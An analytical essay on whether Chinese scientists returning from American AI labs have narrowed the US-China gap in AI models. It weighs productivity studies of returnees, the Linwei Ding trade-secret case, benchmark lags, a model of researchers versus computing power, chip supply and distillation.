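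Reporters also tend to interview people who moved, and seldom ask those who stayed in America why they didn't go. If 80 of 100 returnees mention ageing parents, but 80 of 100 people who stayed have the same worry, that worry doesn't explain why one group left and the other didn't. The 87 researchers still at American institutions in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up would make a useful comparison group.

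Many of the people who describe these moves have something to gain from their accounts. Recruiters want clients to believe that talented people are ready to move, and city governments want to show their programmes work. American universities and immigration campaigners can use departures to argue for more funding or easier visas. A returnee who needs official approval to travel has good reason not to complain to a journalist about censorship, and someone applying for a green card may be just as careful about criticising the American government.

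Asking researchers before they choose where to work would give better evidence. In a survey, they could choose between pairs of hypothetical jobs that differ in pay, city, computing power and freedom to travel. Their choices would show, for example, how much extra pay would make up for needing permission to go abroad. Studying real offers would be better still, especially if the study included people who turned down jobs in China.

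ByteDance's hiring records may already contain some of the answers, because some recruits have probably been able to choose between its offices in California and China. The employer is the same in both places, so if the jobs and pay were also similar, their choices would show which country they preferred to live in.

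## What does a returning scientist bring to Chinese research?

A returning scientist brings skills, contacts and a reputation. In two large studies of university science, Chinese researchers published more or better work after returnees joined them. Returnees' own success in China seems to owe a lot to bigger budgets and teams, which could also have helped a good scientist who had never left. Nobody seems to have measured what a researcher from OpenAI or Google adds to a Chinese AI company.

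### Know-how from training a large model

A training run repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its prediction errors, which engineers track with a number called the loss. The loss should fall steadily, but in very large runs it sometimes jumps. In 2022 Google's engineers wrote that the loss had jumped about 20 times while they trained PaLM, then their largest language model. Each time, they went back to a saved copy from about 100 steps before the jump, skipped a few hundred batches of data and carried on. They also trained an earlier copy of the model on the same batches to check whether the data was at fault, and the loss didn't jump.

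That remedy is public, but an engineer who worked on the run would also know which others the team tried first, how long they waited to see if a jump would correct itself, and which warning signs were false alarms. This knowledge can save days of computing time on a very expensive machine.

A returning scientist's knowledge of failed experiments may be more useful than knowledge of successful ones, because successful methods are more likely to become public. If a lab has ten promising ideas and each takes a week to test on its main cluster, a new colleague who has seen seven of them fail could save the lab seven weeks. The saving matters more in China, where chips are scarce. But an idea that failed on one company's data may work on another's, so relying on the colleague's experience could also lead the lab to drop a good idea.

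American law lets employees take their general skills to a new job, but it can treat unpublished results as trade secrets, even if they come from failed experiments and the employee has only memorised them. A former OpenAI researcher can therefore use his experience to fix a failing training run at Tencent, but might break the law by telling his new colleagues everything OpenAI tried last year. Companies can't easily police such conversations, whether the researcher has moved to China or to another American lab.

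### Contacts and reputation

*Returning Scientists and the Emergence of China's Science System* (Cao, Baas and colleagues, 2019) found that returnees actively write papers with researchers in the country they left, which helps connect China to science in the rest of the world.

Scientists can share much of this without moving back. Gao Huajian, a specialist in the mechanics of materials, left Brown University and a post in Singapore for Tsinghua in January 2024, after about 40 years abroad. By then he had trained 35 doctoral students and 37 postdoctoral researchers, more than 20 of whom had become leading figures in China, and had been spending over two months a year there. Hannas and colleagues argue that China may sometimes gain more from such scientists while they are abroad, because they may be more productive there and can still help Chinese institutions.

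Xie and Freeman (2020), in *The Contribution of Chinese Diaspora Researchers to Global Science*, reach a similar conclusion from citations. Papers by Chinese researchers abroad were more likely than other foreign papers to cite work from China, and researchers in China were more likely to cite them in return. Xie and Freeman conclude that these links helped China catch up in science between 2000 and 2015.

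The argument is weaker for closed AI labs. A professor at Brown can lecture in Beijing about his latest results, but an OpenAI employee can't lecture there about an unreleased model. An employee who wants to use their experience openly for a Chinese company has to change jobs.

A well-known returnee may also attract other researchers, as Yao Shunyu may have done at Tencent. *Bootstrapping Science* (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of evolutionary biology departments that hired a star researcher. The existing staff became no more productive overall, but the departments later recruited better people.

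### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents covered Google's AI chips, the network cards used in its AI supercomputers, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

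Meanwhile, Ding discussed a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then began setting up a second company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards. In December 2023 he downloaded the files to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later.

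In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. For espionage, prosecutors had to prove that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in August that they hadn't, and threw out those seven convictions. He wrote that the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

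The seven theft convictions stood, each with a maximum sentence of ten years. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Miller gives his fine as $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

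Ding's case is good evidence that an engineer can take far more in files than he could remember, but it isn't evidence that Chinese AI gained anything. His lawyers said he copied the material to help him remember his own work, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he passed it to anyone, according to The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business. A start-up with Google's designs would also have needed a manufacturer able to make the chips, and American export controls make that difficult. Ding never became a returnee, because the FBI arrested him in California in March 2024.

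We can't tell from one conviction how common such theft is, because we hear only about thefts that companies detect and report. We also can't infer much from the Ding case about Yao or Wu Yonghui, whom nobody seems to have accused of taking anything.

### Do returnees do better work in China?

The best evidence on returnees' own work comes from the Young Thousand Talents programme, the national scheme that offered younger scientists a one-off payment and research money. China published the names of everyone it selected, so economists could follow their careers. Ash and colleagues count 3,589 people selected between 2011 and 2017, of whom 3,083 took up their posts.

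In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang matched returnees from the first four cohorts of the Young Thousand Talents program with scientists who had a similar education and early record but stayed in universities abroad. The returnees went on to publish 27% more papers, including in leading journals, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*.

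The returnees' biggest gain was in papers on which they were the last author, who is usually the head of the research group. They published 2.4 times as many of these as their peers abroad. Only 14% had held a faculty post before they returned, so many had gone from working in someone else's group to running their own. When Shi and colleagues controlled for funding and team size, the ratio fell to 1.4, so money and staff account for about 70% of the advantage. A scientist who had never left China might have done just as well with the same support.

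Other researchers who studied the same programme got less favourable results. Ash and colleagues found that recruits' output fell for about three years after they joined and then recovered, leaving no net change over six years. Hannas and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which output fell by 30%.

The different comparisons probably explain much of this. The 30% comes from comparing recruits with their own earlier output. A new professor has to equip a lab and find students before publishing much, so a study that ends a few years after the move would include the disruption but miss the recovery. People also tend to win awards after unusually good years, so some decline would be likely even if they hadn't moved. Shi and colleagues compared recruits with scientists abroad and looked only at the earliest cohorts, who had more time to settle in.

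Results also vary by field. Shi and colleagues found that returnees did better than their peers in chemistry and the life sciences, where research needs large teams and expensive equipment. In a 2026 working paper summarised by Stanford SCCEI, Shihang Ru and three colleagues found that returning chemists outperformed similar scientists who stayed in America, but returning life scientists fell behind. Returning physicists did slightly better than Chinese peers in America but worse than non-Chinese ones. Shi's team counted papers, while Ru's team used citations and adjusted for the number of co-authors, which would remove some of the advantage of having a large team.

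### Do their colleagues benefit?

Ru and colleagues examined more than 600,000 papers published between 2003 and 2022 in highly selective journals in chemistry, physics, the life sciences and general science. They identified returnees from scientists' names and the addresses on their papers.

They then looked at scientists in China who wrote a paper with a returnee for the first time. These scientists' work scored about 8% higher on a citation-based measure that year and about 15% higher three years later. All of them had already written papers with people outside China, so the gain didn't come simply from a first foreign contact. But returnees are likely to pick collaborators whose work is already improving, which could explain part of the gain.

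Ru and colleagues also found that, at a typical institution, one more returnee was associated with a 17% gain in the quality of work by scientists who had never written a paper with a returnee or with anyone abroad. That is surprisingly large, because if each returnee really raised quality by 17%, five would more than double it. Ru and colleagues controlled for how strong each institution already was, but universities that attract returnees may also be getting new buildings, better students and larger grants.

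Ash and colleagues had a better way to separate returnees' influence from a university's general improvement. They compared scientists in departments that gained a recruit with scientists in other departments of the same university and in the same field elsewhere. Scientists who gained a colleague through the programme eventually published about 0.6 more papers each. The extra papers were in good journals, but not in the top tenth.

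Further evidence suggests that these scientists learned from the recruits and didn't just share their money. They didn't acknowledge more grants in their papers, and the gain was larger in big departments, where any extra money would have been split among more people. The gain came from recruits with foreign doctorates, but 39% of the programme's recruits had earned their doctorates in China and gone abroad only afterwards, usually for a postdoctoral job.

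By contrast, Tian (2025) found in *Brain circulation, diaspora and scientific progress* that returnees with Chinese degrees drove the growth in China's research output. Both findings could be right, because Tian studied output, while Ash and colleagues studied how recruits helped other people. Researchers with Chinese degrees might publish more because they already know how Chinese universities work, while those with foreign doctorates might have more to teach their colleagues.

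In mathematics, returnees seem to have reduced their colleagues' research output. *Economic Incentives and the Quality of Return Migrant Scholars* (2020) covers 953 people hired by leading Chinese mathematics departments between 2000 and 2017. After the programme began, new hires at the most elite universities had stronger publication records than earlier hires. But among mathematicians already working there, those exposed to the new recruits published about 15% less than those who weren't, after adjusting for co-authors. The recruits and existing staff seldom wrote papers together. The publication data come from only seven departments, two of which hired nobody through the programme before 2016, so problems at one or two departments could have affected the result.

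After 1992, when many Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States, American mathematicians working on the same subjects published less. A new mathematician may mainly bring competition for journal space and promotion, while a new chemist can bring equipment and methods that the whole department uses. Like chemists, staff at AI labs work in large teams with shared tools. But the labs also have to divide a limited supply of chips, so a senior recruit's project could slow down everyone else's.

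### Are the best scientists the ones who return?

The first Young Thousand Talents recruits were very good, but those who turned the offer down were better. Shi and colleagues compared 399 people who accepted with 73 who declined:

| Before the move | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Rank by output among young scientists with Chinese surnames in America | Top 15% | Top 10% |
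| Had a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants a year | $4,439 | $30,365 |

The gap in faculty posts is much larger than the gap in papers. Scientists who already ran a lab abroad had less to gain from moving than those who worked for someone else and could get their own lab in China. So the programme seems to have attracted people whose careers had gone less well, though not necessarily people with less talent. Their success in China, once they had money and staff, supports that reading.

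Ru and colleagues found that more-cited Chinese scientists in the United States have become more likely to return, relative to less-cited ones. They split the scientists into a top and a bottom half by citations and compared how likely each half was to return. Between 2003 and 2022, the gap shifted by about three percentage points in favour of the top half. In chemistry it shifted by about five points, and chemists account for almost all of the overall change.

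This doesn't contradict Shi and colleagues. The recruits they studied accepted offers between 2011 and 2013, and a lot has changed since then, including the quality of Chinese universities. The finding also doesn't mean that the very best now go home. The top half of a profession includes many people who aren't among its very best, and Ru and colleagues measured how much the gap in return rates between the top half and the rest changed. If the top half had been five points less likely to return than the rest in 2003, a three-point change would still leave them two points less likely in 2022.

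Ru and colleagues report that returns grew from 31 scientists in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, but this growth may be exaggerated too. They could only identify returnees who published in an elite journal after arriving in China. In 2004, a scientist who went home to a poorly equipped lab might never have done so. China's share of papers in these journals rose from about 4% to 27% over roughly the same period. If a returnee's chance of publishing in them rose by the same factor, the true number of returns grew about sevenfold instead of 45-fold.

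People who choose to return differ from those who don't, and some of the differences would affect their work wherever they lived. All of these studies face this problem, and they handle it in different ways.

| Study | How the researchers dealt with selection | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, in Stanford Center on China’s Economy and Institutions | Compared recruits with people who declined the same offer, and with similar scientists abroad | People too settled abroad to apply are missing |
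| Ash and colleagues | Matched recruits with similar scientists outside the programme | CVs and papers don't record ambition or family plans |
| Ru and colleagues, in Stanford SCCEI | Studied co-authors who already had foreign partners | Returnees may choose partners who are already improving |
| *Economic Incentives and the Quality of Return Migrant Scholars* | Compared mathematicians hired before the programme, with and without exposure to recruits | Only seven departments |

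Matching works best when researchers can compare people whose careers were on the same path before one of them moved. In the talk *Nummus, Manus and Returnee Scientist Productivity*, Yanbo Wang described pairing scientists for the Young Thousand Talents study by discipline and by the trend in their earlier publications. But two chemists with identical records may still differ in ways that affect their later work. One might have gone home because she had a good idea and needed a lab to test it, and she would probably have done well anywhere that gave her a lab.

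### From university science to AI companies

These findings may not apply to AI companies. Ru and colleagues didn't cover computer science, and the Young Thousand Talents programme recruited professors. According to VoxChina's *Returnees and Innovation*, most research on highly skilled returnees is about academics and entrepreneurs. Few AI researchers who join Tencent or ByteDance belong to either group.

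A researcher returning from a closed AI lab could have more to teach than a returning chemist. Chemists publish most of what they discover, so their new colleagues in China have probably read it already and can learn only the details that papers omit. OpenAI and Google keep whole methods private, so someone who has used those methods knows things that can't be learned from papers, though the law limits how much they can share.

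On the other hand, the knowledge becomes outdated faster. The gain for returnees' co-authors in Ru's study took three years to reach 15%, and AI companies replace their leading models several times in that period. Hannas and colleagues say that in science generally, what a returnee knows becomes less relevant with time. The exact settings for one model may be useless within a year, but the ability to design a good experiment should last much longer. Yang Zhilin left America in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so Moonshot's recent success can't rest on American secrets he took home.

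More money and staff probably help returning scientists at companies too. Yao was one researcher among many at OpenAI, and Tencent put him in charge of two departments. This resembles the move from another professor's lab to one's own, which accounts for much of the Young Thousand Talents recruits' success. If Tencent's models improve, some of the improvement will come from the extra chips and engineers, and perhaps from a reorganisation that an existing Tencent manager could have led.

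Chinese companies could measure how much returning researchers add. Tencent, for example, could check whether its teams waste less computing power on failed training runs after a researcher from an American lab joins, and compare the change with that in teams that received the same chips and budget but no such recruit.

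## Have returns narrowed the gap between American and Chinese AI models?

Returning researchers have probably not measurably narrowed the gap. On the broadest index available, the best Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap was only about four months in January 2025, when DeepSeek, whose founder studied in China, made the best Chinese model. By late 2026 the gap seemed to be growing again, although ByteDance and Tencent had put researchers from Google and OpenAI in charge of their models.

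The gap might have been even wider without returnees. To judge that, we need to know how much a few extra researchers can speed up a lab and what else helped Chinese companies keep up.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one score, adjusted for each test's difficulty. From 2023 to the end of 2025, American companies made every model that set a record on the index, and Chinese companies took between four and 14 months to match each record. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found a similar gap with its own tests in April 2026, putting DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind.

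Then in July Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the best public American models at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Shockwave* (2026) reported that it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another widely used ranking, just behind two American models.

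K3 did much worse in mathematics and simulated cyberattacks. It solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, while some American models solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government testers, found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

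The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), put Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, using a preliminary ECI score of 155.5. *Kimi K3*, an article in the open-models newsletter Interconnects, suggested three to five months. The ECI is probably the better guide to general ability, because over half of the Artificial Analysis index consisted of agent tasks and short coding problems, which companies can target in training.

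American companies pulled ahead again in the autumn. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that in early December no Chinese model was in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index. The best, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The gap was four points in January, but that figure isn't comparable because Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version of the index in late October. On the new version alone, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in a little over a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

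The size of the gap in months depends on the rate of progress used to convert it from points. Epoch AI found that the top ECI score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, more than 18 points above the estimate for K3. At that rate, the gap would be about 16 months. But American scores rose much faster during 2026. They passed K3's level in February or March, so a Chinese model no better than K3 would have been nine or ten months behind in December. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro, so the lag is probably shorter.

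Percentages are even less useful. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cited Stanford's figure of 2.7%, and six months later China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called a gap of around 3% the lowest on record. Stanford's figure comes from Arena, where the best models have ratings of about 1,500, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points. With that lead, users would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100, which is little help in estimating how long the Chinese company would need to build an equally good one.

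### Models that only the labs can use

These comparisons all use announced or released models, but American labs often use better ones internally. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview starting on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model in April but gave it only to selected partners, and the general public got a related model, Fable 5, in June. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI at 161. If that is right, Anthropic's researchers had probably been working with a better model than K3 for almost five months when Moonshot announced K3.

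Chinese labs also use models before releasing them. But scaling01 argues that American companies test theirs for longer, which could add about a month to the gap, and that they were holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty.

scaling01 also estimates how long Chinese companies will need to match Mythos Preview. Extending their past progress gives a date of March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. This is more than twice the lag for K3, because it counts forward from the best American model that anyone outside the labs knew of, rather than back to the last one that K3 had beaten.

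### Did models improve after returnees took charge?

The table uses Epoch AI's scores, except for K3's, which is scaling01's estimate. Each Chinese model's lag is the time between its release and that of the last record-setting American model it beat.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Last American record beaten | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 4 months |
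| Alibaba's Qwen3, updated version | July 2025 | 145 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 4 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | about 155.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 5 months |

Liang Wenfeng at DeepSeek and Lin Junyang, who then led the Qwen team, both studied in China, while Yang Zhilin at Moonshot has an American doctorate. His two models had slightly longer lags than the other two, but the scores are too imprecise to support a comparison. Epoch's uncertainty range for R1 is a little over four points wide, which equals more than three months of progress at the usual rate.

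Yang founded Moonshot, so we can't compare the company before and after a returnee took charge. It has done well under him. CAISI judged its K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model when it came out, by which time Yang had been back in China for six years.

ByteDance is the best evidence that senior recruits matter. Wu Yonghui took over basic research there in February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek overtook every other Chinese company. A year later, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 was the top Chinese model on Arena. But Wu may have led the research from California, and ByteDance was also spending heavily on chips. We don't know how well ByteDance would have done with the same budget under its previous research head.

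Yao Shunyu became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025, when most observers thought the company was behind its Chinese rivals in language models. A year later, Tencent's HY4 model was outside the world's top 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Huxiu. Nobody can yet credit Yao with narrowing the gap, but it is too early to call his appointment a failure, since a new leader may need a year just to rebuild the training systems and hire a team.

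DeepSeek shows how much a lab's position can change for reasons other than returning researchers. Under the same founder, it went from about four months behind with R1 to about eight with V4 Pro, although the second figure comes from CAISI, which uses a different measure. In December 2026, its V4.1 Flash was also outside the top 20. If DeepSeek had hired a famous scientist from OpenAI, many people would have credited him with R1 if he had joined in 2024, or might have blamed him for the later results if he had joined in 2025. Like DeepSeek's founder, Yan Junjie, who founded MiniMax, the maker of the top Chinese model in December, has only Chinese degrees.

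### How researchers and computing power combine

Economists describe research as a process that turns two inputs, researchers and computing power, into better methods. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard version of this to AI labs. They write the total research effort, F, as

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

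K is the computing power a lab uses for experiments, L is the work of its researchers, and γ is the weight given to computing power. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a lab can replace one input with the other.

If σ is above 1, chips and researchers are substitutes. A lab with few chips can make up for much of the shortage with more or better researchers, who design smaller experiments and choose them more carefully. If σ is below 1, a lab needs both. At zero, a lab with enough people to run ten experiments but enough chips for only four will run four, and hiring more researchers won't raise that number.

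Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years. If the two are good substitutes, labs should have responded by using much more computing power per employee, and they did.

But labs were also training much larger models, and an experiment on a small model may not predict results in a large one. So Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate, using as the input the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its best model. These experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers. The second estimate gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that computing power is a strict bottleneck.

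The two estimates are very far apart, and we can't tell from the data which is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Their staff numbers also include people in sales and operations. Still, the estimates are plausible extremes for working out what returnees could do.

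### What if 1% of American researchers changed sides?

Suppose America and China each have 100 units of research labour, measured by skill as well as hours. America has 100 units of computing power and China has a sixth of that, which is close to one estimate for 2027. Suppose also that labour and computing power have equal weight, and that one unit of labour moves from America to China.

| | Substitutes (σ = 2.58) | Computing power is the bottleneck (σ near 0) |
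|---|---|---|
| American research effort | down 0.5% | no change |
| Chinese research effort | up 0.75% | no change |
| Effect on the gap after a year | 4 to 5 days | none |

In the first case, China gains more than America loses because its researchers do more of the work that chips do in America. I assume that progress is proportional to research effort, so half a per cent of a year is just under two days, and three-quarters of a per cent is just under three. This assumption is generous, because Whitfill and Wu allow for each extra bit of effort to add less than the one before. Giving researchers four times the weight of computing power raises the total only to about six days.

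In the second case, both countries have more researchers than they have chips to support, so moving one researcher makes no difference. If American labs instead had chips to spare, losing 1% of their researchers could reduce their effort by up to 1%, equivalent to nearly four days a year, but China would still gain nothing.

In a normal year, about 1.7% of Chinese-origin researchers in America seem to go back to China. They make up only about a third of the research workforce there, so America loses roughly 0.6% of all its researchers this way. In the first case, that would narrow the gap by less than three days. If returns built up until a tenth of all American research labour had moved to China, and nobody had replaced it, the gap would shrink by about a month and a half every year in the first case. But America has replaced those who left, and its number of Chinese-origin researchers has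 probably grown.

The people who leave could also be far better than average. If 1% of researchers do 5% of the useful work, the effect would be a little over three weeks a year instead of four or five days. That would matter if it continued, but it would be hard to see in an index where the uncertainty about a single model is several months.

### Know-how can close a gap only once

The example covers only the labor a returnee adds. A returnee from a leading lab also brings what that lab has learned, which affects the gap in a different way.

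If a Chinese lab is seven months behind OpenAI, it would probably reach OpenAI's present level in about seven months through its own experiments and other people's papers. A researcher who arrives from OpenAI today can therefore save the lab at most those seven months. He would save less than that, because part of the delay is due to a lack of chips, which he can't fix.

If half of the lag comes from missing knowledge, all of OpenAI's know-how could save a Chinese lab at most three and a half months. If one recruit knows a tenth of it, that recruit saves the lab about ten days. A second recruit from the same team saves less, because the two know many of the same things. A year later, most of what they brought will be out of date or widely known.

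When a researcher leaves for China, the United States keeps the know-how but loses the researcher's future work until it finds someone as good to take over. China gains both the know-how and the future work.

By this rough estimate, what one well-placed person knows could help a Chinese lab more in the first year than the work of dozens of ordinary returnees. This is the strongest reason to care about moves such as Yao's. A steady supply of such people could also keep the lag permanently shorter, since each would arrive with newer knowledge. But copying can't put a lab ahead, because as the lag approaches zero there is less left to copy, and the lab has to rely on its own ideas and chips.

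### Chips matter more than a few researchers

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Huxiu cites a forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would each control the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips by the end of 2026, five times as many as ByteDance's Seed and more than 36 times as many as DeepSeek.

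Chinese labs can use more chips than they own. Many have legally rented Nvidia chips in other countries (Stanciuc 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*), and K3's success drew Washington's attention to the practice. Smugglers have also brought chips into China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there, which is more than many of the largest AI data centres use.

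In November 2026 the US government closed the rental route with a new export rule. If it also enforced its rules against smuggling and withdrew the licences it has granted for Nvidia's H200 chip, America would have twelve times as much computing power as China in 2027 instead of six times as much, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026).

In the model above, halving China's computing power would cut its research effort by about 14% if researchers and chips are good substitutes, and by half if chips are the bottleneck. The 1% of American researchers who moved to China added 0.75% to that effort. To offset even the smaller loss, China would need about 20% more researchers, all as good as those it has.

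The people who run Chinese labs mostly agree. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin said that a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years. He said that American labs could devote huge amounts of computing power to the next generation of research, while Chinese companies needed most of theirs to serve customers. Yao was more optimistic at the same event, but he too said that success would depend partly on whether China could make its own advanced chips.

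These leaders have reasons to stress chips. They would like Washington to relax its controls, and blaming a shortage is easier than admitting bad decisions. But their companies have also spent a lot of money renting chips abroad, which suggests that they do believe they are short of them.

Scarcity has had some benefits. In written testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan argued that efficiency is much more central to research in Chinese labs than in American ones, largely out of necessity. This focus on efficiency hasn't made every Chinese model cheap to run. Huxiu reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.4 costs $5.08 per task on the Artificial Analysis tests, and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 15 points higher at $1.01 per task.

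Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones, but China has so little computing power that they would be years behind if nothing else mattered. Chinese labs must be making up the difference with knowledge, and returnees are only one possible source of it.

### Learning from rivals without hiring them

Much of the knowledge is public, in papers and open-weight models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how this openness helps Chinese labs stay near the frontier despite their limited computing power. For example, Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 says the model's design is similar to that of DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot, the best-known returnee's company, therefore built on the published work of a lab whose staff mostly trained in China.

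Chinese companies also learn directly from American models through distillation. A company sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can transfer skills that took the original developer months of experiments to develop, without any researcher changing jobs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

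The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models. That may go too far, because distillation can teach a model to solve particular kinds of problem but doesn't show engineers how to keep ten thousand chips working together. scaling01 thinks that distillation explains some of China's progress but that nobody knows how much.

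The timing fits distillation slightly better than returns. Scaling01 estimates that, between August and October 2025, Chinese models' scores on the Artificial Analysis index began to rise faster than American models' scores. Tencent hadn't yet appointed Yao, and Wu was the only famous recruit who had recently taken over a large research group. But scaling01 doesn't put much weight on the date. The estimate relies on the two Chinese labs that improved fastest, and catching up is easier than leading because the leader has already shown which directions work.

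The staff figures support the remaining explanation, which is that China has many capable researchers who trained at home. Even at DeepSeek, at most 30% of authors with traceable careers had ever had an American affiliation. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that China's strength lies in having dozens of good AI companies. Model rankings support this. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, ByteDance and MiniMax have each topped one within two years, and no single person, returnee or not, can have been essential to all of them.

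### Could a few people still have made the difference?

The best case for the returnees starts with Moonshot, whose founder learned to do research at Carnegie Mellon, Google and Facebook. In July 2026 Moonshot had the Chinese model closest to the American frontier. ByteDance rose to the top of a Chinese ranking within about a year of hiring Wu. In both cases one person chose what hundreds of others worked on, and the model of labour and chips misses that influence because it counts each leader as one worker among many. A leader who avoids one bad decision about a large training run can save a lab months. And as Washington closes off rented chips and American companies make distillation harder, people may become the main way unpublished knowledge reaches China.

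However, Chinese labs led by people who had never left came at least as close to the frontier in January and July 2025. The gap grew in the second half of 2026, after most of the famous moves. Good leaders also come from inside China, as Liang and Yan show, so Yang should be compared with whoever his investors would have funded instead, who might have done nearly as well.

I think returns have mattered more to particular companies than to the gap as a whole. Moonshot would probably not exist without Yang. But without Moonshot, the best Chinese model in July 2026 would have been Z.ai's GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and China would have been a few months further behind for a while.

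Tracing particular methods would be a more direct test of the effect of know-how. Suppose OpenAI had used an unpublished training technique in 2025. If signs of it appeared in Tencent's models soon after Yao and Tian Yonglong arrived, and in MiniMax's and DeepSeek's only a year later, the recruits probably brought it. If all three companies adopted it at about the same time, it probably came from papers, distillation or independent discovery. Former employees of the labs could help identify such techniques, although trade secret law would limit what they could reveal.

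### When AI systems do the research

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which could change how valuable human researchers are. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task would take a skilled person if a model has a 50% chance of completing it. In November 2026, it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

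Writing code is only part of research. A returnee's most valuable skill may be judging which experiments are worth running. To test whether a model has that skill, researchers could give it and a group of human experts the same open-ended research problems, let each choose which experiments to run, and compare how much computing power they needed to reach equally good results. Even a model that needed less computing power than the experts might do less well on projects that last months, where an early mistake takes longer to discover.

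In Whitfill and Wu's model, if AI can fully replace researchers, a lab's labour consists of its staff plus all the copies of the AI that its chips can run. A lab with 1,000 researchers and no AI copies would lose 0.1% of its labour when one researcher leaves. If it also ran AI copies equivalent to 5,000 researchers, it would lose less than 0.02%. Labs could then add labour by adding chips, and America has far more chips than China.

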